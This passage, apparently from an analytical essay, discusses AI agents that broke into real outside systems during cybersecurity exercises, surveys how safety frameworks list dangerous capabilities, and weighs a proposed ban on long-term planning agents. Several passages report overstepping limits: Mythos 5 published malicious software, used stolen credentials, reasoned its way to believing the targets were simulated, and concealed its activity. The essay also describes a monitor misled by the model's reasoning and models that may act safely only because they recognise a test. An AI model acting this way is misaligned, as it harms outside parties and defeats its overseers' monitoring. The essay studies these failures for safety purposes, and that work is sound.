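Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, favoring conclusions that let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that a maintainer who used AI coding tools must be a planted character, although many real programmers use them. It made such arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so weak reasoning ability can't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they did not have details of the training.

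### Four break-ins

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model decided it was inside a replica of the entire internet and attacked unrelated systems, then stopped when it recognized a real company. Its stopping may have been luck, since it did so within ten actions in only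 5.5% of replays from that point. The fourth case, which Anthropic has studied less, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that could not abort its task.

The main failure in the Mythos 5 case was in judging evidence, an ability close to forecasting. The model could judge the evidence well when nothing depended on its answer. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

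A good score in a forecasting tournament may therefore be weak evidence of an agent's judgment when one of the possible answers would end its work. An adviser whose only task is forecasting has less reason to favor one answer, which is an argument for keeping forecasters as advisers.

When Anthropic added a line saying that the target was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. In the UK replay, 16 statements had no effect. Their position may explain part of the difference, because the UK researchers had put them inside a longer summary. Anthropic found that a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the latest message, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

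In these cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal activity or coordinate with other agents. In the UK incident, Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity, and one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left. Mythos 5 may have concealed its activity in the UK case because a person was in its way, whereas the obstacles in Anthropic's cases were mostly automatic.

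The break-in by Mythos 5 did include something like persuasion, though the model may not have intended it. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, also a language model, on the record of the incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it could not read Mythos 5's reasoning but only about 1% when it could, because it accepted the repeated claim in that reasoning that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 did not need to model the monitor to have this effect, since the monitor was reading the same arguments Mythos 5 had used to justify its actions to itself.

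### Rare cases from one kind of test

Järviniemi and colleagues also found behavior like that in the UK incident when they put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles. Most of the newer models more often said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

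Newer Claude models attacked much less, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. The researchers could not tell whether these models were safer or just better at recognizing the test. Working out what a tester is looking for uses theory of mind, so progress in that ability could make dangerous models look safe. GPT-6 Astra's runs are also hard to interpret, because in 89% of them it correctly said that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

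Severe incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no others as serious as its four known cases. But the known cases come mostly from cybersecurity tests, in which the model is assigned to break into something and the usual safeguards are off, so they offer little evidence about how often an agent would manipulate a customer or a voter in ordinary use.

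People are also more likely to discover incidents that leave traces on a network. The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and Anthropic's search began with network activity. An adviser that skewed its forecasts to steer a minister would leave no such trace. Because harm by agents is easier to see, we can't conclude from the record that agents do more harm than advisers.

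Even a well-documented incident can be hard to interpret. Anthropic said in July that its cases were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their targets as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs.

### How the lists classify the abilities

*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) contains an early list of dangerous capabilities that influenced later lists. It has separate entries for long-horizon planning and for persuasion and manipulation. Theory of mind has no entry of its own but is part of two others. Deception includes predicting how a lie will affect someone, and "political strategy" combines planning with an understanding of many people at once. The list gives high scores in forecasting competitions on world affairs as an example of skill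 at political strategy. Treating such scores as a warning sign seems too broad, since a system can estimate the chance of a coup from past frequencies without knowing how to organize one.

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review backed by about 30 countries, lists theory of mind among the capabilities that could help an AI system escape human control, along with persuasion, deception and the ability to make and carry out plans. It does not list forecasting. The 2026 edition discusses influence and manipulation mainly as malicious uses of AI, and treats loss of control as a separate risk.

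The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" as a single item in its list of capabilities that could be sources of risk, much as Bostrom placed forecasting under strategizing in 2014. The ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive is a separate item. Harmful manipulation is also one of four risks that need particular attention, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons such as biological ones, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organization. A company that signs the Code therefore has to consider forecasting when it looks for risks, but it has to assess manipulation as a risk in its own right. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

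AI companies also publish frameworks that list the abilities that would require extra precautions. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in 2023, then dropped it in April 2025. The company said it would handle persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It reserved the framework for severe harms that are measurable and either sudden or irreversible. Anthropic, in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky but left persuasion out because it did not think anyone understood the ability well enough.

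Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. A representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed new tests with human participants. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse, and a model's awareness of its situation and ability to act unnoticed under misalignment.

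| List | Forecasting | Long-horizon planning | Theory of mind | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | A sign of skill at political strategy | Own entry | Part of deception and political strategy | Own entry |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Absent | Part of acting as an agent | Own entry | Own entry |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | No category of its own | Part of loss of control | No category of its own | Own category |
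| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025 | Same entry as planning | Same entry as forecasting | Absent | Own entry, and one of four main risks |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Absent | Long-range autonomy, for further study | Absent | Dropped |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Absent | Only as part of autonomous AI research | Absent | Left out as poorly understood |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Absent | No threshold of its own | No threshold of its own | Own threshold |

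The lists only partly support the claim that forecasting is safer. They include manipulation as a concern more often than forecasting. But the two lists that mention forecasting connect it with strategy, and only one list names theory of mind, the ability that the claim singles out. Most name a harmful use of understanding people instead of the ability itself. This is sensible given the persuasion experiments, in which models changed many people's minds with little information about them.

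These lists reflect the companies' judgment rather than measured risk. OpenAI dropped persuasion five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation, and no experiment in between could have justified both decisions. The companies disagreed about which harms belong in such a framework and whether ordinary usage policies can address them. Google DeepMind (2026) calls its own threshold exploratory. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest version as an improvement but says that it still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

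Agreement among the lists is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people wrote them. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the 2023 list, chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and chaired one of the working groups that wrote the EU Code. His view may well be right, but the three documents are not independent sources for it.

### A proposed ban on long-term planning agents

Bengio also co-wrote *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024) with Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. They treat planning as the decisive ability, arguing that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They define these agents as systems designed to rank plans by how well each is predicted to serve a goal over a long period.

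Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent trained to collect as much reward as possible far into the future has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing how they reward it, and that a capable enough agent might succeed. Testing can't rule this out. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape control is dangerous, and testers may learn nothing from a safer test, because a capable agent could recognize it and behave well until it was over. Cohen and colleagues therefore want the ban to apply before anyone builds such an agent, with strict controls on the resources needed to build one.

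The experience of 2026 supports their claims about testing more than their claims about motive. The UK researchers could not tell whether newer models had improved or had noticed the test. But Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises they were given, and Mythos 5 caused trouble by trying too hard to finish a task, not by protecting its future rewards.

The proposal would not restrict systems that forecast world events, however accurate, if they only answered questions. It also would not restrict a system that manipulated people within a single conversation, because the system would not need to plan far ahead. A government worried about propaganda would therefore need other rules.

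Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this general approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that restrictions on who may build powerful AI are hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread, and make society depend on a few developers whose failures would matter more. They prefer to strengthen defenses that work no matter who builds the AI. The UK incident partly supports this view, because an alert maintainer stopped the attack. But UK AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, which a more capable agent might overcome.

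A ban would also need a workable definition. Companies already sell agents that can do tasks a skilled person would need days to finish, so a rule against the ability to plan that far ahead would cover many useful products. A rule against rewarding distant results would be narrower, and would probably allow an agent trained with MONA, which does not reward later results. To enforce this rule, a regulator would have to inspect how a company trained its model, because two agents that carry out the same two-year plan may have learned to do so from very different rewards.
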